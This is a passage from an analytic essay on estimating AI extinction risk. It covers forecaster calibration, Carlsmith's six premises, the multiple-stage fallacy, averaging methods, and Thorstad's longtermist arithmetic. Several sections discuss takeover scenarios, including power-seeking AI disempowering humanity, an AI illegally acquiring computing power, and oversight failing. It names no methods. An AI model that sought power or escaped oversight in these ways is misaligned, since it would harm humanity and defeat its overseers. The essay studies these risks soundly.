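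- 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score
- 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors

They conclude that no one could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. That is true of the record they imagine, but a record of only rare events could reveal the habit. Suppose we asked the second forecaster about a thousand independent events, each with a true chance of one in a million. He would give each a 1% chance and so expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none would. If his figures were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so this result would be strong evidence that he overestimates rare risks. Somebody could build such a test, but it would only show how he handles rare events in general, and we would still have to assume that he handles AI in the same way.

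We will learn very little from how the extinction forecasts themselves resolve. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compare them. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, the experts' median of 3% will have implied a 97% probability of that outcome, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% will have implied 99.62%. The likelihood ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.9962, or about 0.974. Someone who had trusted the two figures equally would lower her credence in the experts' figure only from 50% to 49.3%.

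Forecasters do have a record on nearer questions, such as when a machine will pass a certain test or how much governments will spend on military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts and think that success at predicting milestones is evidence that forecasters will continue to predict milestones well. They warn that the questions are often narrower than they sound. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question's terms defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

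A good record of predicting AI milestones would be a reason to trust a forecaster's view of how fast AI will advance. It would be much weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about whether people could control the result, which is where the two camps differ most. The evidence is weaker still for forecasts far into the future. Tetlock, in a passage that Masrani quotes, sees no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

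*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* proposes a way to make nearer-term questions more informative about catastrophe. The opposing sides should agree in advance on an event that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on how much it would change each side's estimate. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 50%, and both accept that some observation is ten times as likely on the pessimist's theory. Three independent observations of that kind would raise the sceptic's estimate to 91% and the pessimist's to 99.9%. If such events did not appear, both estimates would fall, provided the two sides had also agreed when to expect them.

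The method works better for extinction than for existential risk in Bostrom's wider sense, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Extinction by 2100 is a definite event, but no observer could be sure that a loss of potential was permanent, because recovery might still come later. Two people who give the same probability to an "existential catastrophe" may therefore have different events in mind, and a tournament could not score their forecasts without first choosing a definition that one of them might reject.

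## Combining several estimates into one probability of doom

Even if we accept credences about unprecedented events, the case for AI risk depends on combining them into one meaningful number. Any story in which AI destroys humanity has several steps, and people disagree about all of them. Published calculations give probabilities from one in ten thousand to about two in three. Much of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, but some comes from how people divide the story into steps and which kind of average they use.

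### A long chain of weak causes

In *Godseed*, an early critique, Özkural (2014), who was designing AI systems himself, accused Bostrom and Yudkowsky of making an improbable event look probable by asking readers to grant a series of unlikely claims: that AI will be an autonomous agent, that it will have harmful drives, and that it will improve itself at great speed. He argued that a long chain of weak causes leads to a conclusion so improbable that we can treat it like Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imagined object orbiting the sun that nobody can disprove.

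Özkural is right that a chain of premises becomes less probable as uncertain premises are added. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If each of four premises has a 10% probability given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in ten thousand. But at 50% each, the chance is 6.25%, which is far higher than the chance of an orbiting teapot, and Özkural gives no numbers to show which case applies. Some of his premises also don't belong in the chain. The claims that human preferences can be made coherent and that the United Nations could control a powerful AI concern proposed remedies, and the danger is no smaller if they are false.

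The other side had not given numbers either. A member of Less Wrong had earlier asked the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, to state its probabilities and show how it reached them. In reply, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel predicted that a formal version of the argument would leave the probability of disaster too uncertain to support either alarm or complacency.

### Carlsmith's six premises

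Carlsmith (2021) made the fullest attempt to explain how such an estimate is reached, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He estimates how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

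| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
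| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them doesn't require the premises to be independent. The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very difficult to build, but he was less sure that companies would often end up with systems that were unsafe in practice yet still tempting to use, since testing should reveal many problems and firms would fear liability. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that humanity might well respond in time after a disaster of that size.

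Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, roughly as Goertzel had predicted. He also regarded 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Small changes would be enough, since raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% gives a total of 10.6%.

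In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to about 4.6%. The shorter version does not require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is slightly lower. The difference is trivial compared with the range he had already acknowledged. Carlsmith concedes that this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone with less settled views might be much less consistent. If she gave every premise 60%, she would arrive at 21.6% for an argument in three steps and 4.7% for the same argument in six.

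### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which implies a total of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures for the last two implied a 25% chance of success, while the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

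The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. According to the account of the *multiple stage fallacy* on Less Wrong, the error is more likely to be in the figures for the last two stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged those stages as they looked in advance, without imagining how he would see Trump after watching him win the earlier ones. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Readers who know that overconfidence is common would have been reluctant to give such high figures.

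Yudkowsky also warns that forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome and give middling probabilities to everything. Multiplied over enough stages, middling probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely, but they can also make a remote event look too likely. If the true probability at each of six stages is 10%, the combined probability is one in a million. A forecaster who won't go below 30% at any stage will get about 700 in a million. So the habit makes estimates of AI risk too low only if the true conditional probabilities are fairly high, which is part of what Özkural and Yudkowsky disagree about.

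Carlsmith knew of the criticism and replied that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. A direct guess at the conclusion can hide this too. Showing that one method is prone to bias doesn't show that another is better.

A dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows how hard the fallacy is to diagnose. In a review, the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he thought it 70% likely that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and if that fails, 70% likely that better methods succeed. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that people shut the machines down after a near miss, and finally a 20% chance that the machines are unable to defeat humanity. The probability that every safeguard fails is:

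0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already said he was explicitly assuming that the earlier stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms replied that someone can say he is conditioning on earlier failures without adjusting his numbers enough. At the third stage, for example, the failure of ordinary training to make AI safe is evidence that the problem is hard, which is a reason to expect less from better methods. If the chance that better methods work falls from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30%, the blogger's probability of doom rises from 2.6% to 9.1%. Probability theory requires him to consider such revisions but doesn't determine their size.

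Harms also shows how splitting a risk into stages can inflate the estimate of it. To survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive AI in each of them. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99% is a sensible estimate of the chance of surviving it. Using the same figure for every year implies a 63% chance of doom within the century.

His complaint about missing routes is easier to settle. The blogger's five stages leave out people who misuse an obedient AI, a danger he separately put at 8%. Harms adds that humanity might gradually lose power through competition with machines, or a single rogue system might do enormous damage even if most others were safe. Since the five stages cover only one route, their combined probability is a lower bound on the total risk.

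### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. If powerful systems appear, people may survive because the systems' goals keep them from destroying us ("alignment"), or because people can detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. As in Carlsmith's argument, each story's probability is conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

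| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues say that this approach moves the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. The calculation has the same form as before, because doom still requires several things to go wrong together. It is also just as sensitive to the number of steps, since adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of doom. The philosophers consider further stories, such as a stalemate between rival AIs or rescue by aliens, but treat most of these as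 special cases of oversight or alignment.

The new framing changes the effect of a reader's caution. A reader who gives 10% to any speculative claim will put the risk of doom at 0.01% if the argument lists four premises that must all be true for doom, but at about 66% if it lists four stories about survival, any one of which would be enough. She can't use general scepticism to choose between these figures, because it favours whichever outcome is treated as the default, so she has to judge the claims themselves.

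Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. They reason that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but whether 75% is too confident depends on their arguments against those two possibilities. They argue, for instance, that AI systems and people would compete for resources, and that no oversight could stay reliable enough as the machines grew more powerful. Their estimate also covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070, so the similarity between his 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% doesn't show agreement.

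### How 18.7% became 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, Bates argued that people who multiply single best guesses miss the effect of their own uncertainty. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed somebody would invent human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk that such an AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe. The respondents' direct estimates of that risk averaged 23.2%, which is somewhat higher, as Yudkowsky would expect.

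Bates then took one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Low answers have a strong effect because later high answers can't make up for them. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% to the last question would not raise that. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the simulated results.

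A smaller example, in which a catastrophe requires three steps, shows what causes the fall from 18.7%. Each step has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and we think the two values are equally likely. If these probabilities vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a chance of 0.9 | Number of combinations | Chance of catastrophe in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
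| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

Seven of the eight combinations lie below 10%, but the mean of all eight is 12.5%, which is also the product of the average chances of each step, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however widely the values vary. So Bates's random draws should have left the ordinary average near 18.7%, and the essay puts it at perhaps around 15%. Nearly all of the fall to 1.6% comes from using a different average.

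### Which average to act on

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of several numbers is their sum divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is a root of their product, the square root for two numbers, the cube root for three, and so on. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converted the result back to a probability. In the three-step case this gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%.

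The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool the opinions of different forecasters. If three equally well-informed experts give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4%, almost all of it due to the most worried expert. But the eight combinations in the table are possible situations that one person cannot tell apart, rather than the opinions of eight experts. Readers of Bates's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the geometric mean leads to bad decisions in such cases.

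A bet illustrates the objection. In each round, someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it. One coin has a 49% chance of heads and the other has a 1% chance. Over many rounds, heads will come up about 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Suppose you win £80 on heads and lose £20 on tails. If you relied on the 9% figure, you would refuse the bet and miss an average gain of £5 a round.

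In the three-step case, the figure to act on is therefore the arithmetic mean, which is 12.5% if the steps are independent. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and a measure certain to prevent it costs 10. In seven of the eight combinations, the measure costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Yet buying it in all eight would cost 80 units and prevent expected losses of 100, because the net gain in the one dangerous combination exceeds the net losses in the other seven.

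Bates replied to this criticism that the choice of average matters less than the whole distribution, since a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. This is a good point if someone can find out which world we are in. If the buyer could learn the right combination in advance, she would buy the measure only in the dangerous case. Her average gain would rise from 2.5 units to about 7.9, so the information would be worth up to 5.4 units to her. Bates therefore wants funders to spend more on finding out how risky our world is. But a spread of answers among 42 people isn't the same as a spread of possible worlds, since some of the variation may come from temperament or from different readings of the questions. Bates admits that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.

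Bates acknowledges that the method is also "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, determines the chances of all three steps in the earlier example, so that they are either all 0.9 or all 0.1. In that case, the total is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the figure to act on is the mean of the two, 36.5%.

Someone who sets conditional probabilities correctly will reach the same total without listing the cases. Her credence in the first step is 0.5. Given that it happens, Bayes' rule raises her credence that she is in the dangerous case to 0.9, so her credence in the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that both steps happen, her credence in the third is about 0.89.

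0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%

If she forgets to update, she will enter 0.5 each time and get 12.5%, about a third of the true risk. This is the first error in Yudkowsky's account of the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith's premises probably share causes of this kind. If AI is hard to control, companies are more likely to release dangerous systems, and people are less likely to regain control afterwards. Bates drew each answer from a random respondent, which discards any such links that the respondents had in mind. It would have been better to calculate an overall probability for each respondent and then average the results.

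Some links between steps, however, lower the total risk below the figure for independent steps. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, so a trillion-dollar disaster could make the final loss of control less likely. For example, if two steps are each equally likely to have a chance of 0.9 or 0.1, and one is high exactly when the other is low, the probability that both happen is always 9%. It would average 25% if the two chances varied independently.

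## Adding up risk over centuries

If humanity survives AI in this century, it still has to survive every century after that. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are spread over ten million centuries, so the value of preventing a catastrophe now depends on the risks in all the later ones. David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that Bostrom and his successors have mishandled those later risks. He accepts their ethics for the sake of argument, including the premise that future lives count as much as present ones, and disputes only the arithmetic. Surprisingly, he finds that a high estimate of existential risk often weakens the case for reducing it.

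### What a billion years of survival requires

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes period risk, the probability of catastrophe within one period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the probability of catastrophe at any time over many periods. If the period risk is r in each of n centuries, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)^n. At a risk of 1% per century, humanity has a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand centuries.

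Bostrom credited a cut in risk of one in a hundred million with saving a hundred million lives. Thorstad argues that this works only for a cut in cumulative risk, one that gives humanity an extra 10^−8 chance of living through the whole billion years. Humanity's chance of surviving for ten million centuries must then be at least 10^−8. With a constant risk r in each century, the limit is:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

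10,000,000 × ln(1 − r) = ln(10^−8) ≈ −18.4

r ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−6

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r when r is small. Risk would have to stay below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk for the present century at one in six, about 90,000 times as high. The apparently tiny cut therefore requires a very large cut in the risk per century, spread over centuries that people now alive can hardly influence. A single reckless generation could also make the average too high. If people today run a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million.

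Thorstad is right about what the multiplication needs. But since Bostrom expects very little risk after technological maturity, he can treat the 10^−8 as a cut in the present danger alone. The size of the gain then depends on whether that expectation is correct. Suppose instead that risk stays at 20% in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 centuries in all, counting the present one. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, his cut of 10^−8 is worth:

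5 × 10^9 lives × 10^−8 = 50 lives

A constant 20% risk per century is itself a bold assumption, since it puts the chance of survival below 10^−8 within 83 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. Thorstad's calculation assumes a constant risk, so he needs a separate argument to show that the risk will stay constant.

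### One danger among many

Thorstad's second charge is that people who estimate the value of removing one danger forget the others, which he calls background risk. His example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes would achieve. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life, and that the money would remove 1% of the biological risk. On their highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century, the programme would save 10^16 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^12 years of life, at 12.5 cents each.

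But the people whom the programme saves from disease would still face AI, nuclear war and everything else. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to about $50 per year of life, even if the programme keeps working in every century. If it works only in this century, it costs $250. A century contains 10^12 years of life, and the programme lowers this century's total risk by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002:

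10^12 × 0.0002 ÷ 0.2 = 10^9 years of life

$250 billion ÷ 10^9 = $250 per year of life

By comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. If the biological risk is only 0.008% per century, the cost of the biological programme rises from $31 to more than $60,000.

The fall depends heavily on the assumption that the other dangers recur at the same strength every century, and some may not. If the main danger from AI lies in the first machines that greatly surpass people, humanity might face it only once. If the only background risk were a single 20% chance of extinction in that transition, the original 12.5 cents would rise only to about 16 cents, because four-fifths of the expected future would remain.

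### Why higher risk does not make safety more valuable

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, applies the same reasoning to all risks together, using a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century is worth v if humanity gets through it. The risk r is the same in every century, and every catastrophe means extinction, which leaves out Bostrom's cases of survival with lost potential. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is:

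v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r

Now let some project cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risk. The chance of getting through rises by f × r, so the project is worth:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = fv

The risk r has cancelled out. When r is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity's expected future is shorter, and these effects offset each other exactly. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are therefore both worth half a century's value. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century.

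The pessimist's case gets worse if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, as one might prefer to do because cutting risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.01v ÷ r, which is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Neither comparison includes the cost of reducing the risk. If a danger is large because hardly anyone has worked on it, a given sum may buy a much bigger reduction. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that reducing risk may be harder when the risk is already low.

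Cutting risk in every century helps less than one might expect. With r at 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* later extended the model to interventions whose effects last for different lengths of time and to more complicated patterns of risk.

Later centuries might also be worth more than the present one, because they hold more people or better lives. If value grows linearly, so that successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the future that opens up after the danger is worth v ÷ r², and the project is worth:

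f × r × (v ÷ r²) = fv ÷ r

Higher current risk lowers the value of reducing that risk. The results for a 10% cut in risk show that faster growth raises all the values and makes them more sensitive to risk.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linearly | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
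| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Value might grow with the cube of time if a civilisation settled space in all directions. In *High risk, low reward*, the journal version of the paper, Thorstad doubts that such growth would start soon enough to help a pessimist. He also considers exponential growth, which can make the sum infinite despite a constant risk if it is fast enough. At a risk of 20% per century, this happens once value grows by 25% per century, or about 0.22% per year. Thorstad replies that nobody should project such growth for ever, since income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. This is a good reply, but it means the result requires a limit on growth as well as a constant risk.

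Uncertainty about the level of risk also favours the optimist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. Over a century, Stern's figure comes to about 9.5% and Ng's to about 1%. A cut of one percentage point is worth about 0.1v on Stern's figure and 1v on Ng's. Someone who finds the two equally credible should value the cut at 0.55v, as if she were sure that the risk was 1.8% per century. This is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because a long future adds more to the average value.

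In a summary for an Oxford blog, Thorstad concludes that many people in this debate may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". Those who want more spending on existential risk call the danger high, and those who want less call it low. But unless the danger is going to pass, a higher risk usually lowers the long-term value of reducing it, so each side's estimate tends to support the other's position.

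### How many people the future will hold

Thorstad's remaining objection is to how future populations are estimated. Bostrom's assumption of a billion people at a time is modest compared with some later figures. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that the Milky Way could support 10^25 lives per century for 10^11 centuries, or 10^36 lives in all. Thorstad objects that this figure estimates how many people a region could support, while demographers try to forecast how many will live there.

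Their forecasts point the other way. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and about 2.3 by 2022, and most developed countries have long been below the level that keeps a population steady. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then to shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears worked out what would happen if the average settled at 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would be at most 83% as large as the one before, so all future generations together would be less than five times as large as the present one:

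0.83 + 0.83² + 0.83³ + … = 0.83 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.9

Geruso and Spears estimate that 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even if no catastrophe ever happens. Bostrom's 10^−8 reduction in existential risk would then be worth at most 300 lives. On this view, raising the birth rate might do more good than preventing extinction.

The projection extends the kind of trend that Masrani distrusts, and does so for two thousand years. Groups with large families might become the majority, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. He adds that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but they can't establish how people will live in the year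 4000. They also don't apply to minds that run on computers, which account for much of Bostrom's higher estimate of 10^52 lives. Thorstad accepts that someone could program such minds to multiply until they approached the limit.

Assumptions about population can matter even if humanity settles other stars. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity starts to settle space after a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending to reduce extinction risk then does more good than ordinary health spending if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away. Expansion slows to a two-hundredth of the speed of light, and the threshold falls to about 0.15% per century.

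### If the danger passes

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level for good. Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and 0.01% in each later one. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect the equivalent of 10,000 centuries, including this one. Cutting the present risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by 0.2f, so it is worth:

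0.2f × 10,000v = 2,000fv

A 10% cut in this century's risk was worth a tenth of a century at a constant risk, but is now worth 200 centuries. Thorstad accepts that a time of perils could restore the enormous value of reducing risk, but only if it is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives the value of the same cut when the risk stays at 20% until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
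|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. Both will have long and happy lives if they survive. The first has good reason to spend heavily to survive Saturday. The second will almost certainly die within the year, whatever he does on the first day, and might as well enjoy the time he has.

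A short time of perils also removes the paradox about pessimism. If the danger lasts only one century, doubling the risk doubles the value of cutting it by a given fraction. If the danger lasts longer, high risk in the remaining perilous centuries lowers that value, which is greatest when the risk per century is roughly one divided by the number of perilous centuries. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't apply to someone who thinks the risk is high this century but low in every later one.

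Thorstad asks why anyone should think that risk is high now but will later fall. Pessimists think that risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Since technology will keep becoming more powerful, the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Pessimists who expect it to fall have to explain what will bring the danger under control.

Sagan and Ord hope that greater wisdom will reduce the risk. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to estimate the most that unity could achieve. He argues that some countries already contain 5% of the world's people, so a single world government would serve at most twenty times as many people as they do. It would then have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas the fall from 20% to 0.01% is two-thousandfold. But the risk need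 not fall in proportion to a government's concern about it. A treaty that ended an arms race might remove nearly all the danger from that race. Thorstad's stronger objection is that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would keep risk so low for so long.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic argument in 2020. In his model, risk grows with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety measures, H:

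risk = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here δ, ε and β are constants. As people become richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they should move more workers and research into safety. If they do this quickly enough, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, which leaves a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objects that pessimists mostly fear new technology, such as AI and engineered viruses, rather than consumption, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that resources go where they do most good, but each country would prefer that others pay for safety. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*,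 a reader suggested that the result mainly reflects the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. If so, the model describes precisely how risk could fall but gives little independent reason to expect that it will.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk for the next century at only one in ten thousand, against one in six for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence or a deliberately spread disease. Settling other star systems might offer more, because nothing travels faster than light, but people would need many millennia to spread that far. If the risk stayed at 20% per century until then, they would almost certainly never get there.

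Bostrom's followers also suggest that AI itself could end the time of perils, since a well-designed superintelligence, or a single government that used one, might be able to prevent every later catastrophe. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a serious gap in his case against Bostrom, who expects superintelligent help with later dangers. If AI either kills everyone or makes civilisation secure for good, we should expect the time of perils to be short. But lasting security would require a machine that can suppress every other danger and that people can trust indefinitely. A power strong enough to do this could also impose the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. The argument also won't persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, as one reader commented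 under *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply by Bentham's Bulldog.

### How much a small credence changes

Defenders can avoid having to show that a time of perils is likely. Richard Yetter-Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a 99% chance of low stakes has surprisingly little effect on the expected stakes. Give 1% credence to the time of perils that lasts one century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%:

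0.01 × 2,000fv + 0.99 × fv ≈ 21fv

About 20fv of this comes from the hypothesis that is almost certainly false. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar calculation for a much larger future. Even if Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives has only a 0.01% chance of being right, and Thorstad's points about cumulative and background risk lower the value a hundredfold, reducing extinction risk by 10^−20 still saves 10^26 lives in expectation. He treats the demographic forecasts the same way, since a 1% chance that humanity will try to create as many people as possible lowers the expected number of lives only a hundredfold.

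Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post of December 2025, that defenders assume the 1% without justifying it. They need several strong claims to be true together: risk is high now, it will drop by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and it will stay down for perhaps a million years without exception. They usually also assume a very large population and few bad outcomes. Detailed stories about the distant future exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and he thinks anyone who gives one of them as much as 1% must justify it. Making similar assumptions about population and then about disputed moral theories lowers the probability by further factors of ten each time.

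Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that he had offered the 1% only as an illustration. He objected that Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", as if that were enough to set the hypothesis aside. He is right, because the 2022 paper describes the hypothesis as probably false, and something that is probably false can still have a 10% chance of being true. But Thorstad is right that the number then needs support. In the example above, a credence of one in 2,000 in the hypothesis roughly doubles the value of the cut compared with a constant risk, while a credence of one in 10,000 raises it by only a fifth. Neither side has given an argument precise enough to choose between those figures. With a future as large as 10^52 lives, far smaller credences would be enough, and the dispute is then about whether such small credences should guide decisions.

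### What the objection leaves untouched

None of Thorstad's models gives a reason to think that the risk from AI is small. In most of them he assumes a risk of 20% per century and calculates how much reducing it would benefit the long future. For people alive now, protection is more valuable when the risk is higher. If eight billion people face a 20% risk of extinction in their lifetimes, cutting that risk by a tenth saves 160 million of them in expectation. If the risk is 2%, cutting it by a tenth saves 16 million.

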